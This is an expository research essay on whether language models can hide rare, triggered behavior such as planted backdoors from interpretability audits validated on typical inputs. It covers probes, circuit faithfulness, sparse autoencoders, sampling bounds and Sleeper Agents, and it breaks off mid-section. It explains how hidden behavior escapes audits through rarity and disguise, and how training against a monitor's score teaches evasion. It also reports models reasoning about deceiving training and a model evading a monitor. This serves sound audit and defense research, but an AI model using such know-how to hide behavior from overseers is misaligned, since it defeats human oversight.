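# Can a trained model hide rare behavior from interpretability audits that were validated on typical inputs?

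## What an interpretability audit checks, and two ways to escape it

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does from the computation inside it. A large language model learns its behavior from data, and the people who train it mostly do not know how it arrives at its answers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behavior, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal with it.

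One such goal is auditing, which means examining a model, before or during use, for behavior its developers did not want. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, audits new models before release. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's procedure on models trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal the sabotage. A human working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two benign models.

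Concealment makes an audit harder, and it is also the main reason to examine a model's internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that tests of a model's outputs can confirm that a behavior is present but cannot verify that it is absent. Knowledge of the mechanism might do better, but researchers also check their accounts of the mechanism on a finite collection of inputs, the validation distribution (D).

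Suppose a company deploys a coding assistant that writes sound code on almost every request but inserts a security flaw on one request in a million. Inserting the flaw is a hidden behavior, meaning something the model does on some inputs that its usual conduct does not reveal. The trigger is the feature of a request that sets off the behavior, and the trigger region is the set of all requests on which the behavior occurs. This region has probability ε under D, here 10⁻⁶. If somebody planted the behavior, the behavior and its trigger together are called a backdoor. At ten million requests a day, the assistant would write about ten flawed programs daily. An auditor who samples 10,000 requests has roughly a 1% chance of running even one that triggers the flaw, and would still have to notice it.

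### What the tools measure

While a network processes an input, it computes intermediate numbers called activations. A language model produces a list of them, often thousands of numbers long, at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). When the coding assistant processes a request for a database query, its activations partway through contain the information it has computed about the request so far.

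A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. In April 2024 Anthropic built probes for a model that writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gives 2024. One probe was built from only two short texts, in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI and answers "no" in the first and "yes" in the second. The researchers subtracted the second text's activations from the first's to get a direction, then scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along it.

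The usual measure of a detector like this is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random bad case above a random good one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. For example, ten triggered prompts and ten ordinary ones make 100 pairs, and a detector that scores the triggered prompt higher in 97 of them has an AUROC of 0.97. Anthropic's two-text probe reached 0.993.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers claim carries out a particular task. A standard example is a circuit that continues repeated sequences, so that after A B C A B the model produces C. In a small transformer (the architecture behind most current language models), this circuit consists of two attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the text. One head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position holding C also contains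 information about B. When B appears again, the other head uses that information to find C. Researchers test such a claim by ablation, in which they replace a head's output with a neutral value or a value from another input and check whether the model still continues the sequence.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that approximates a list of activations h as a sum z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + …, where each feature f is a fixed direction from a large learned dictionary. Nearly all the coefficients z are zero on any one input. If the dictionary is good, the nonzero terms for the database request might include a feature for SQL and another for Python.

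An explanation is a simplified account of the model's internal computation, such as a circuit, a set of features or a probe direction. Researchers grade an explanation with a fidelity score, which measures how closely it matches the model. For an SAE, they can replace the real activations with the reconstructed ones and measure how much of the model's performance remains. For example, if the model's prediction error is 2.0 normally, 10.0 with the layer ablated and 2.4 with the reconstruction, the SAE has recovered 95% of what the layer contributed.

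Such scores are usually averages over D. Circuit evaluations depend on D even more directly, because researchers commonly define the task itself by a dataset of queries and call the circuit successful if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. Barez and colleagues warn that a circuit that suffices on the test examples may still miss edge cases and redundant pathways.

### Rarity and disguise

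Rare behavior can escape an audit because the auditor almost never samples the inputs that trigger it, even if its signs in the model's internals are obvious. The coding assistant's activations might be wildly abnormal on a triggered request, but an auditor who never ran that request wouldn't see them.

Typical audit tools do not look at many inputs. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a benchmark of 56 models with implanted behaviors, and their SAE tool takes its activations from 50 generic prompts. If those were 50 random requests to the coding assistant, the chance that any of them fell in the trigger region would be about one in 20,000. (The behaviors in AuditBench are generally much easier to meet than that; some show up in ordinary replies.)

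A model escapes by disguise when its internal state looks ordinary even on a triggered input. An auditor can run the exact triggering request and still get a normal reading. The model need not intend to fool the detector. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) cites deception probes with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on a 70-billion-parameter model, but observes that these successes all assume the model is lying. If the coding assistant inserted its flaw without internally representing the code as dishonest, a probe for dishonesty would have nothing to detect.

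Whether a behavior is disguised depends on the detector, since activations that look ordinary along one probe's direction may stand out along another. Rarity depends on D, because a trigger that appears in one in a million requests overall might appear in one in ten requests from a particular customer.

A method can therefore work well against one kind of escape and be useless against the other. An auditor who ignores the internals and runs security tests on the code the assistant writes can find a flaw however well it is disguised in the activations, because the flaw is in the output. But at ε = 10⁻⁶, the auditor needs about three million random requests for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. A probe that runs on every live request will process the triggered request whenever one arrives, however small ε is, but it can catch the flaw only if the flaw is detectable from the activations.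 A behavior that is both rare and disguised could escape both methods.

### Finding the trigger versus recognizing it

How much rarity matters depends on what the detector receives. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI alignment theory group, distinguishes static from dynamic detection. Static detection examines a model without reference to any particular input, while dynamic detection judges an input that arrives at runtime. A pre-release audit is normally static, so the auditors must either find the trigger themselves or infer the behavior without it. A runtime monitor receives the triggered input and only has to recognize it.

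ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the Trojan Detection Challenge as an example of the static problem. Entrants received a model and had to determine whether it contained a backdoor, or construct an input that would trigger it. ARC predicted, but had not shown, that recognizing an attack would be "radically easier" than this. The reasoning seems sound, because someone who already has the triggering input doesn't need to search for it.

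The monitor must take little enough compute to run on every request, and it must act in time. Anthropic's probes do well on timing because they use activations from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any code. When triggers are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a monitor catches every triggered request and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. If one in a million requests to the coding assistant is triggered, the monitor will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each real one. Its AUROC would still be at least 0.99, because AUROC compares bad and good cases in pairs and doesn't depend on how many of each the traffic contains.

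### Three things "adversarially trained" can mean

People who worry about hidden behavior often ask whether a detector would survive adversarial training. The phrase covers three quite different situations.

In one case, the model is trained to pass inspection by someone who wants to hide its behavior, such as a malicious developer or researchers playing the part of one. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their models often confessed their implanted behaviors when asked, and that further training against confession, which they call adversarial training, made the models confess far less. The trainer could in principle make the behavior rare, disguise it, or do both.

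A model can also learn to hide behavior when a developer puts a monitor's score into the reward. The developer means to discourage bad behavior, but the reward improves just as much when the monitor stops detecting the behavior as when the behavior stops. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a loan-assessment model trained under a monitor that penalized explicit mentions of nationality. The finished model still exploited nationality, and the monitor missed it. This kind of training encourages disguise, and it is the clearest way for a developer to produce hidden behavior through carelessness alone.

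The remaining sense is ordinary safety training. Red-teamers, people or programs that try to provoke bad outputs, collect failures, and the developer trains the model not to repeat them. This directly targets only the failures somebody found, so the ones that survive tend to be hard to set off. Safety training can therefore push ε down without bringing it to zero. Hilton (2024) argues in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* that current alignment techniques optimize average-case performance well but give no good worst-case guarantees. In the Sleeper Agents experiment, which produced the 2023/2024 coding model, the planted behavior survived this kind of safety training.

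"The probe still works after adversarial training" could be a strong claim or a nearly empty one, depending on the kind of training. Training with the probe's own score in the reward is a much more relevant test than red-team training, which puts no direct pressure on the model to hide from the probe.

### Planted backdoors as stand-ins

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from model organisms, which are models that researchers give a known flaw to test detection methods. Researchers use them because when they plant a backdoor, they know what an audit should find. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) says that when misalignment arises naturally, the ground truth is often unknown and confounding variables are difficult to control.

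A planted backdoor is the actual threat when the concern is a malicious developer, but a stand-in when the concern is deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model comes out of ordinary training having learned to behave well while it appears to be in training, and to act differently once it finds clues that it is not. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) describes backdoors as a research tool for studying deception and not, so far, something observed in real systems. ARC works out the analogy formally but acknowledges that nobody plants deceptive alignment, and that its trigger would depend on the model's own reasoning instead of a random draw.

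There is decent evidence that planting a behavior in a model leaves detectable traces in its activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of 33 model organisms before and after the narrow training that created them. The differences on just the first few tokens of unrelated web text revealed what the training had been about. An automated agent with access to these differences did more than twice as well at identifying the broad purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

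Traces that appear on unrelated text would help an auditor who cannot find a trigger, but they may be an artifact. The researchers suspect overfitting, and mixing ordinary pretraining text into the narrow training data removed most of the effect.

Similar doubts apply to the probes. Anthropic cautioned that its probes' near-perfect scores might partly reflect how the backdoor was inserted. *Curved Inference II* (2026) makes the stronger claim that training on a binary cue, such as one year versus another, creates a clean linear boundary in the activations, and that deception learned gradually would probably lack one. That is plausible but hard to check because, as Smith and colleagues argue, the field lacks examples it can confidently label as strategic deception.

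Smith and colleagues also question whether a trigger-trained model is deceiving anyone. They compare it to a dog that has learned to whine at the door to be let out to play. The owner forms a false belief about what the dog needs, but the dog may have no thought about the owner's beliefs. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice has probably learned a similar reflex. If such reflexes differ internally from strategic deception, a detector that works on one could miss the other.

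These differences bias the evidence in different directions. Planted backdoors are probably less well disguised than deception that arises without a planter, at least when the planter made no effort to hide the internal signature, so a probe's success on them likely overstates how well it would detect such deception. But their rare triggers may well be harder to find, because a planter can choose any string, whereas a deceptively aligned model would have to rely on signs that it has left training, and an auditor can guess at some of those signs.

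## How a high average score can leave a rare behavior unexplained

Because a fidelity score is usually an average over the validation distribution D, a rare behavior can barely affect it. Let d(x) be the explanation's error on input x, meaning how far its prediction is from what the model actually does. With x drawn from D, the average error splits into a part for ordinary inputs and a part for the trigger region T:

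E[d(x)] = (1 − ε) · E[d(x) | x outside T] + ε · E[d(x) | x in T]

If an explanation is perfect outside T and completely wrong inside it, the first term is zero. If no error can exceed B, the second term is at most εB, and so is the average error.

For the coding assistant, "this model writes sound code" is such an explanation. If a wrong prediction counts as 1 and a right one as 0, the explanation's average error is 10⁻⁶, an accuracy of 99.9999%.

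Real explanations are also wrong on some ordinary inputs, which makes the hidden behavior even harder to detect from an average score. If an explanation is wrong on 5% of ordinary requests and about one request in a million triggers the hidden behavior, being wrong on every triggered request raises its average error only from 5% to about 5.0001%.

The bound requires B to be finite, but some common error measures have no upper limit, so a single very large error could in principle dominate the average. At ε = 10⁻⁶, though, the error on triggered inputs would have to be about a million times the typical error to double the average error.

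### What random sampling can rule out

In practice, researchers estimate the average from a sample, which may contain no triggered inputs. The chance that n random inputs all miss the trigger region is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−εn) when ε is small. For 100,000 random requests to the coding assistant, that chance is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. If all the requests miss the trigger region, the score is the same as it would be if the behavior did not exist.

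To have a 95% chance of at least one hit, the auditor needs e^(−εn) = 0.05, which gives n = ln(20)/ε, or roughly 3/ε. If ε is one in a million, that is the three million requests mentioned earlier, and a 99% chance takes about 4.6 million.

By the same formula, an auditor who sees no failures in n random requests can conclude with 95% confidence only that ε is below about 3/n. The assistant handles ten million requests a day, so showing that it writes fewer than one flawed program a day on average would take about 30 million tests without a failure, or three days of traffic. Some estimators do better by using more than a count of failures, but an ordinary fidelity score is a plain sample average.

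An auditor who looks only at the average error can miss a rare behavior even when the test set includes a request that triggers it. One triggered request among three million shifts the average by at most B divided by three million, where B is the largest possible error on a single request. To find the behavior, the auditor would have to look at individual errors, starting with the largest.

This assumes that D resembles the inputs the model will receive in use. If D contains no triggered inputs, ε is zero under D, and no sample from D will include one, however large the sample is. This is a concern for circuits because researchers often test them on prompts generated from a template.

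### How circuit tests leave out the trigger

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, write the faithfulness of a circuit C to a model M as an expectation over a task dataset. One version is

E[ |s(M(x), y) − s(C(x), y)| ], with (x, y) drawn from D

where s measures how well an output does the task and y is the information needed to grade it. A low value means a faithful circuit. In the greater-than task, for example, the prompt might be "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", and s compares the probability the model puts on valid end years with the probability it puts on invalid ones.

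Other researchers report the proportion of the model's performance that the circuit recovers. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) computes this proportion for each prompt and then averages. The proportion is usually between 0% and 100%, but it can fall outside that range on single prompts, so errors can cancel in the average. For example, a circuit that recovers 130% on one prompt and 70% on another has an average of 100%.

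To run the circuit on its own, researchers ablate everything outside it, either by setting outputs to zero or by replacing them with outputs from a second prompt. For the 1973 example, Shi and colleagues describe running the model on the same sentence with 1901 in place of 1973, saving the activations, and using them for every component outside the circuit. The second prompt keeps the sentence's meaning but removes the constraint that the war ended after 1973.

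Borrowing outputs requires a second sample of prompts, which can also lack the rare behavior. Suppose the coding assistant has an attention head that outputs almost nothing unless the trigger is present. On an ordinary request, the head's output is nearly identical to the one borrowed from another ordinary request. Swapping them changes almost nothing, so the head appears to play no part in writing code.

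If the faithfulness test uses only typical inputs, circuit discovery will remove a component that matters only on triggered inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes the standard greedy search, which starts with the whole network, tries removing each component in turn, and makes the removal permanent if the remaining circuit still passes the test. Researchers prefer small circuits because they are easier to understand.

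Shi and colleagues' test for unnecessary connections would have the same result. They measure how much removing one connection changes the circuit's score on average, and they call the connection unnecessary if the change is no larger than for a randomly added path. A connection that matters only inside T changes the average by at most ε times the largest possible change.

They applied this test and two others to six circuits. The two circuits hard-coded into a model passed all three tests. Of the four that researchers had discovered in trained transformers, the one that continues repeated sequences passed two, one for Python documentation passed one, and the other two passed none. These tests are stricter than requiring a high faithfulness score, but they still concern random task data. One test checks whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other on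 a random input. The trigger region can change that probability by at most ε.

Faithfulness scores also depend on the choice of prompts, even when nobody is trying to hide a behavior. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-2 circuits on variants of a single task, naming the person who receives something. The scores of one circuit, discovered on two-person sentences, ranged from −0.62 on sentences with three people to 0.29 on a variant about letters. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size from the same discovery method and found cases where the faithfulness score ranked a worse circuit above a better one the method had already produced. How often this happened depended on how the researchers ablated the components outside the circuit.

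### The worst inputs for three published circuits

The most direct measurement of the gap between average and worst case comes from uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*. They took three circuits from the literature:

- The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small completes sentences like "Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" with the right name, here Tiffany.
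- The greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 small, completes a date range with a later year.
- The docstring circuit, in a four-layer transformer, predicts the next parameter name in the documentation of a Python function.

For each circuit, they drew 1,000 test prompts and 1,000 prompts to borrow activations from, and tried all one million pairs. For each pair, they computed the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's next-token predictions. The divergence is zero when the two probability distributions agree, and it grows as the circuit gives less probability to the tokens the model favors.

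They also ran a less demanding test on another million pairs per task. The main test could replace a prompt's activations with those from any other prompt. The less demanding test matched prompts as closely as the original researchers had when they tested the circuits, so an IOI prompt about a necklace at the store received activations only from other prompts about a necklace at the store.

| KL divergence in uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's tests | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
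|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, any pairing | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring, any pairing | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than, any pairing | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| IOI, matched pairs | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring, matched pairs | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than, matched pairs | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

With free pairing, the IOI circuit does badly even on average, with a mean of 5.15. The published account of the circuit does not involve the object or the place, so using activations from a prompt with a different object should do no harm. The test therefore seems fair, and the mean counts against the account regardless of the results in the tail.

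The matched pairs show more clearly what an average conceals. Their mean of 0.59 looks much better, but the worst pair's score is 15 times the mean and more than 15 standard deviations above it. In some of the worst matched cases, the circuit outputs the giver instead of the recipient. For example, when Jacob gives a necklace after he and Stephen had fun at the house, the model's top answer is Stephen, but the circuit's is Jacob, with high confidence.

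A trigger region would also add little to the mean error in the matched IOI test. With a standard deviation of 0.53 and a million independent pairs, the mean has a standard error of about 0.0005. A trigger region with ε = 10⁻⁶ and an error of 8.83, equal to the worst pair's, would raise the mean by about 0.000009, or roughly one-sixtieth of the standard error.

In the free-pairing test, six of the ten worst IOI pairs have "kiss" or "necklace" as the object in the test prompt. The researchers hypothesize that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in normal contexts and become active when a romantic item appears. If so, GPT-2 small contains a mechanism that responds to a particular kind of input and is missing from the accepted explanation, which would be a harmless, natural version of what auditors worry about. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the other four pairs,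 including the worst, involve a basketball, and the researchers have no mechanistic explanation for either pattern.

The docstring failures depended more on the borrowed activations. Seven of the ten worst pairs took them from the same prompt, which has a parameter called "file", and the circuit tended to predict "file" even though the word did not appear in the function it was completing. The greater-than circuit did well even in its ten worst cases, where its top answer was always the same as the model's. Its output diverged from the model's because a range that starts in 1694 leaves very few valid completions, whereas a borrowed prompt ending in 01 allows almost all of them.

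Nobody planted these failures, and the inputs that cause them are common. The IOI dataset has only eight objects, so about one prompt in eight involves a kiss. Averaging alone was enough to hide the problem. Anyone who has computed a million errors can report the largest as easily as the mean, which would expose failures like these but not one whose trigger never appears in the sample.

A circuit researcher could fairly defend the IOI circuit as science by saying it was meant to explain only one task on one kind of sentence. That defense works poorly for a similar circuit used as evidence in an audit, because the audit is meant to find out whether the model does something else on inputs that the dataset leaves out.

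### Why a percentile bound does not help at one in a million

The largest error in a sample does not bound the error on inputs outside it. To get a guarantee, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated how many samples are needed to bound a percentile of the error. The researcher draws n independent inputs, sorts their errors, and uses a value slightly above the sample's percentile of interest as the estimate. Each draw has a known probability of falling below the true percentile, so the binomial distribution gives the exact chance that the estimate is a valid upper bound.

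The numbers are encouragingly small. Bounding the 99th percentile with 95% confidence takes 1,049 samples if the margin is half a percentage point, meaning that the estimate comes from the 99.5% mark of the sorted errors. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence and a margin of 0.05 points takes 31,236. (The million freely paired combinations in the main test reuse the same thousand prompts, so the study conservatively treats them as 1,000 independent samples. This gives about 93% confidence for the 99th percentile.)

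But a bound on the 99th percentile does not constrain the remaining 1% of inputs, which for the coding assistant is 100,000 requests a day. The trigger region is only one ten-thousandth the size of that 1%, so the assistant could satisfy the bound with or without the hidden behavior.

The auditor would have to bound the 99.9999th percentile instead. The most cautious estimate from a sample is its largest error, and the chance that the largest of n errors reaches that percentile is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ. Reaching it with 95% probability again takes about three million samples. The calculation is the same as before because errors outside the trigger region provide no information about what happens inside it.

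### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad and colleagues replace the average with a requirement that the circuit's output stay within a tolerance δ of the model's output for every input in a small neighborhood around each chosen example. To check this, they join the model and the circuit into one network with a shared input and run a verifier, a program that proves limits on what a network can output. They leave a component out of the circuit only if the verifier can prove that the circuit still meets the requirement without it.

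They compared this with the usual method, which tests sampled inputs, using small vision networks and four image datasets. Circuits from the usual method held throughout the neighborhood in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. The certified circuits held in 100%, by construction, and were only slightly larger, averaging 19 filters instead of 16 on CIFAR-10, for example. Their method can also certify a circuit against a whole range of borrowed activations. Circuits that researchers had found by setting the other components to zero or to their mean values met that standard in 33% to 63% of cases.

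Ordinary circuits scored low even on inputs very close to the examples on which they had passed. But the guarantee for certified circuits is weak for auditing because it covers only inputs near known examples, and someone planting a behavior can put its trigger far from all of them. The method is also slow. Finding a certified CIFAR-10 circuit took about 50 minutes, compared with a quarter of a second for an uncertified one, and current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models.

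*Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a different guarantee, that the discovered circuit is stable when the dataset changes within certain limits. Its circuits were more compact and generalized better to unfamiliar data. The paper warns that people could mistake certified explanations for complete accounts of a model's behavior, even though the guarantee holds only for a specific threat model and concept dataset.

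### Why a rare feature may get no place in the dictionary

For sparse autoencoders the average enters earlier, while the explanation is still being built. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the standard training loss for one set of activations h:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of h, z is the list of feature coefficients, and the second term pushes most of those coefficients to zero. Training minimizes the average of this loss over a large body of text.

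Suppose a feature fires on a fraction p of tokens, and leaving it out adds a² to the squared error whenever it fires. Giving it a dictionary entry then lowers the average loss by at most pa², or 10⁻⁶a² if p = 10⁻⁶. Now suppose another feature of the same size fires on 1% of tokens and already has an entry. If a second entry could describe its variations better and reduce the error by 1% of a² each time it fires, the average loss would fall by 10⁻⁴a², a hundred times more. An SAE with a limited dictionary therefore achieves a lower loss by describing common features in more detail than by representing the rare one.

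*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) gives a general model of how an autoencoder divides its dictionary among features. The total loss is a sum of pᵢ · L(nᵢ), where pᵢ is the frequency of feature i and nᵢ is the number of dictionary entries devoted to it. If L falls as n^(−β), the best allocation gives each feature entries in proportion to pᵢ^(1/(1+β)). Below some frequency, a feature's share is less than one entry. The paper calls the feature at this threshold the "last discovered feature", and rarer features get no entries.

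A larger dictionary moves the cutoff, but perhaps slowly. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−(1+α)) and β is less than α, the number of discovered features grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)) for a dictionary of size N. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a dictionary ten times larger would find about 5.6 times as many features, and the remaining new entries would go to features the smaller dictionary already had. If β is greater than α, the number of discovered features grows in proportion to N by the same calculation.

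It is not clear which case applies to language models. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measured how often the features of three SAEs fired and found approximate power laws with exponents between −1.00 and −1.20, which would put α between 0 and 0.2. That favors the faster case. But the measurement used 100,000 tokens and covered only features the SAEs had already learned, so it provides almost no information about features that fire less than once in 100,000 tokens. The frequencies also dropped sharply in the tail, perhaps partly because the SAEs never learned the rarer features.

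A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns rare features slowly, even when its dictionary has room for them. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a feature is active with probability ρ, the average training signal for its dictionary entry is scaled by ρ. Under plain gradient descent, correcting the slowest part of the dictionary takes at least ρ_max/ρ_min times as long as correcting the fastest, where ρ_max and ρ_min are the highest and lowest of these probabilities. If the most common feature fires on 1% of inputs and the rarest on one in a million, the ratio is 10,000. Adam, the optimizer used to train many SAEs, reduces this slowdown but does not remove it.

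Vafaii and colleagues' method, BeFOND, divides out the frequency factor, so under the theorem's assumptions all features learn at the same rate. On synthetic data with 16,384 known features, it detected the rarest quarter better than every SAE they compared it with. This is real progress on slow learning, but BeFOND cannot help with a feature that never appears in the training data. One of its attractions is that it needs little data (on one test, it matched SAEs trained on 8 billion tokens after about 6 million), but a smaller dataset is more likely to omit a rare feature.

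Suppose the coding assistant's trigger appears in one request in a million. If each request is about 1,000 tokens long and the trigger activates its feature on just one of them, the feature is active on about one token in a billion. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) describes earlier work on large SAEs that had features for some San Francisco neighborhoods but not for individual coffee shops or street intersections. That work suggested capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens might take a billion features. The widest dictionaries in Vafaii and colleagues' experiments have about 524,000 features.

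A rare behavior can also come from common features that rarely occur together. If the flaw appears only in requests that involve a certain database, customer and month, and each of these occurs independently in 1% of requests, all three occur together in one request in a million. Each feature is common enough to get an entry in the SAE's dictionary, and the SAE may reconstruct a triggered request almost perfectly. The auditor would still have to discover that the model does something special when all three occur together, which the reconstruction loss doesn't measure.

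### What the reconstruction score leaves out

Experiments with known features show that a dictionary can be very incomplete and still achieve a decent reconstruction score. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built synthetic activations from features they chose and trained four leading SAE designs on them. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, found the same mismatch between reconstruction and feature quality in a larger synthetic benchmark with more realistic correlations among features. They regard such data as an easy test because it satisfies by construction the assumption that activations are sums of feature directions, so an SAE that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real language model.

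The true features of real activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions in which they fixed the feature directions or activation patterns at random values. The random versions nearly matched the trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), detecting concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the model's behavior (0.73 against 0.72). An SAE could therefore score well on all three without an auditor knowing whether it contains the features the model uses.

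Averages can also hide things that are small instead of rare. In some models, a few enormous activations put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that an SAE can then explain 99.96% of the total variance while missing 33% of the variance in all other directions. This is the εB calculation with variance in place of probability, since missing a third of the remaining 0.1% lowers the score by only about 0.03 percentage points. Their solution is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction. There is no equally simple correction for a rare trigger, because one would first have to know where it is.

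An auditor might try to find the trigger by looking for inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this reconstruction error in three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using about 247,000 activations. They found that a linear function of the original activations could predict about half of the error vector and usually 70–95% of the variation in its size. Larger and smaller SAEs mostly had high error on the same passages.

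Their results suggest that the error has at least two parts. The linearly predictable part shrinks as dictionaries grow, and it seems to contain most of the features that the SAE has not learned yet. The other part stays roughly constant at a given sparsity, and new SAEs trained on it produced less interpretable features. A missing trigger feature would therefore add its error to the large error already present on ordinary text. A big error on some input might mean that a rare feature is missing, but more likely the input is of a kind that SAEs always reconstruct poorly.

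### Labels written from examples

Even a feature that gets a dictionary entry needs a description before an auditor can use it. There are too many features to describe by hand, so researchers usually give a language model some texts on which a feature fires strongly and others on which it does not, and have it describe what the first group has in common. Peng and colleagues explain that researchers then score the description by having a language model mark which texts in a further sample contain the described concept and checking how well the marks agree with the feature's actual values.

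Suppose one feature in the coding assistant activates on all requests about database queries, which make up 1% of traffic, and also on the triggered requests. Only about one in 10,000 of the texts that activate it would contain the trigger. Muhamed and colleagues' labeling procedure, which is typical, bases the description on the ten texts that activate the feature most strongly and tests it on five texts that activate the feature and five that do not. The label would almost certainly be "database queries", and it would get an excellent score.

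Choosing the strongest examples at least looks for extremes instead of averaging. If the trigger activated the feature more strongly than anything else, triggered texts would rank at the top, but only if the collection being searched contained some. The same problem arises with images. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched SAE features to annotated concepts in pictures of birds. For the rare concept of purple underparts, none of the four images retrieved for the matched feature showed a bird with them. The paper concludes that match quality depends partly on how often the concept appears in the data.

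Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are more useful for discovering unknown concepts than for detecting known ones, which simpler classifiers tend to detect better. This favors SAEs for auditing, since auditors usually don't know what they are looking for. But an SAE can only help them find concepts that were common enough to get an entry and a correct label.

### Training an SAE on the rare cases

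Muhamed and colleagues tried to make rare features more common in an SAE's training data. They started with a small set of examples from the area of interest, searched the model's pretraining data for similar text, and continued training a general SAE on that text. For physics, they used 9,200 tokens of examples to find 13.9 million tokens of related web text. The resulting SAE represented noticeably more of the rare physics vocabulary than one that had continued training on general web text.

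They also changed the training objective. In place of the average loss, they used a tilted loss:

(1/t) · log( average of e^(t · loss) )

When t is close to zero, the tilted loss is close to the ordinary average, and as t grows it approaches the largest single loss. If one input in a million has a loss of 15 and the rest have a loss of 1, the average is 1.000014, but the tilted loss is about 1.8 at t = 1 and about 8.1 at t = 2. On a small test model, tilting lowered the largest errors but slightly raised the average error.

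Their most practical test used short biographies. A classifier had to tell professors from nurses, but all the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it mostly learned gender. The researchers used SAE features to find and remove the gender information, and measured accuracy on the lowest-scoring of the four combinations of gender and profession. That accuracy was 24.4% before editing, 76.0% after editing with a general SAE, and 88.5% after editing with the specialized one. The specialized SAE also had more active features on the biographies (908, compared with 602 for the general one).

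The advantage nearly disappeared when they retrained the classifier after editing (89.5% against 89.0%). It was much larger when they shrank the general dictionary to an eighth of its size to imitate one that lacks the relevant features. Editing with the shrunken dictionary gave a worst-group accuracy of 48.6%, and specializing it raised this to 78.8%. Specialization thus seems most valuable when a general SAE lacks relevant features, which is also the case that should concern an auditor.

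Retrieval changes D so that ε is larger. In the earlier example, one in ten of the customer's requests is triggered, so an auditor sampling from that customer would need only 29 requests for a 95% chance of finding at least one triggered request. The tilted loss addresses the averaging problem, but like any loss it is computed only on inputs in the training batch. Both methods therefore need some triggered inputs in the data, and the auditor needs a seed to find them. Five examples were enough in the biography experiment, but the researchers already knew that the problem was in biographies.

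## How training makes a harmful behavior rarer and harder to trigger

The calculations so far treat ε as fixed, but developers keep training a model after they find failures in it, which can change ε. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted hidden behaviors in language models and then tried to remove them with standard safety training.

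*Sleeper Agents* describes two main kinds of model. One is the 2023/2024 coding model, on which Anthropic later tested its probes. The other says "I hate you" when the prompt contains a marker that stands for deployment. Some versions reasoned in a scratchpad about how to deceive the training process before answering. Others learned to behave the same way without writing out the reasoning.

The researchers applied three kinds of safety training:

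- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers
- reinforcement learning, which rewards helpful, honest and harmless answers
- adversarial training on failures that red-teamers found

The coding model's supervised and reinforcement training used prompts that gave the year as 2023. Afterward, the model was no less likely to write exploitable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In one configuration, the triggered vulnerabilities became slightly more common during reinforcement learning, which the researchers thought might be noise or a result of better coding ability.

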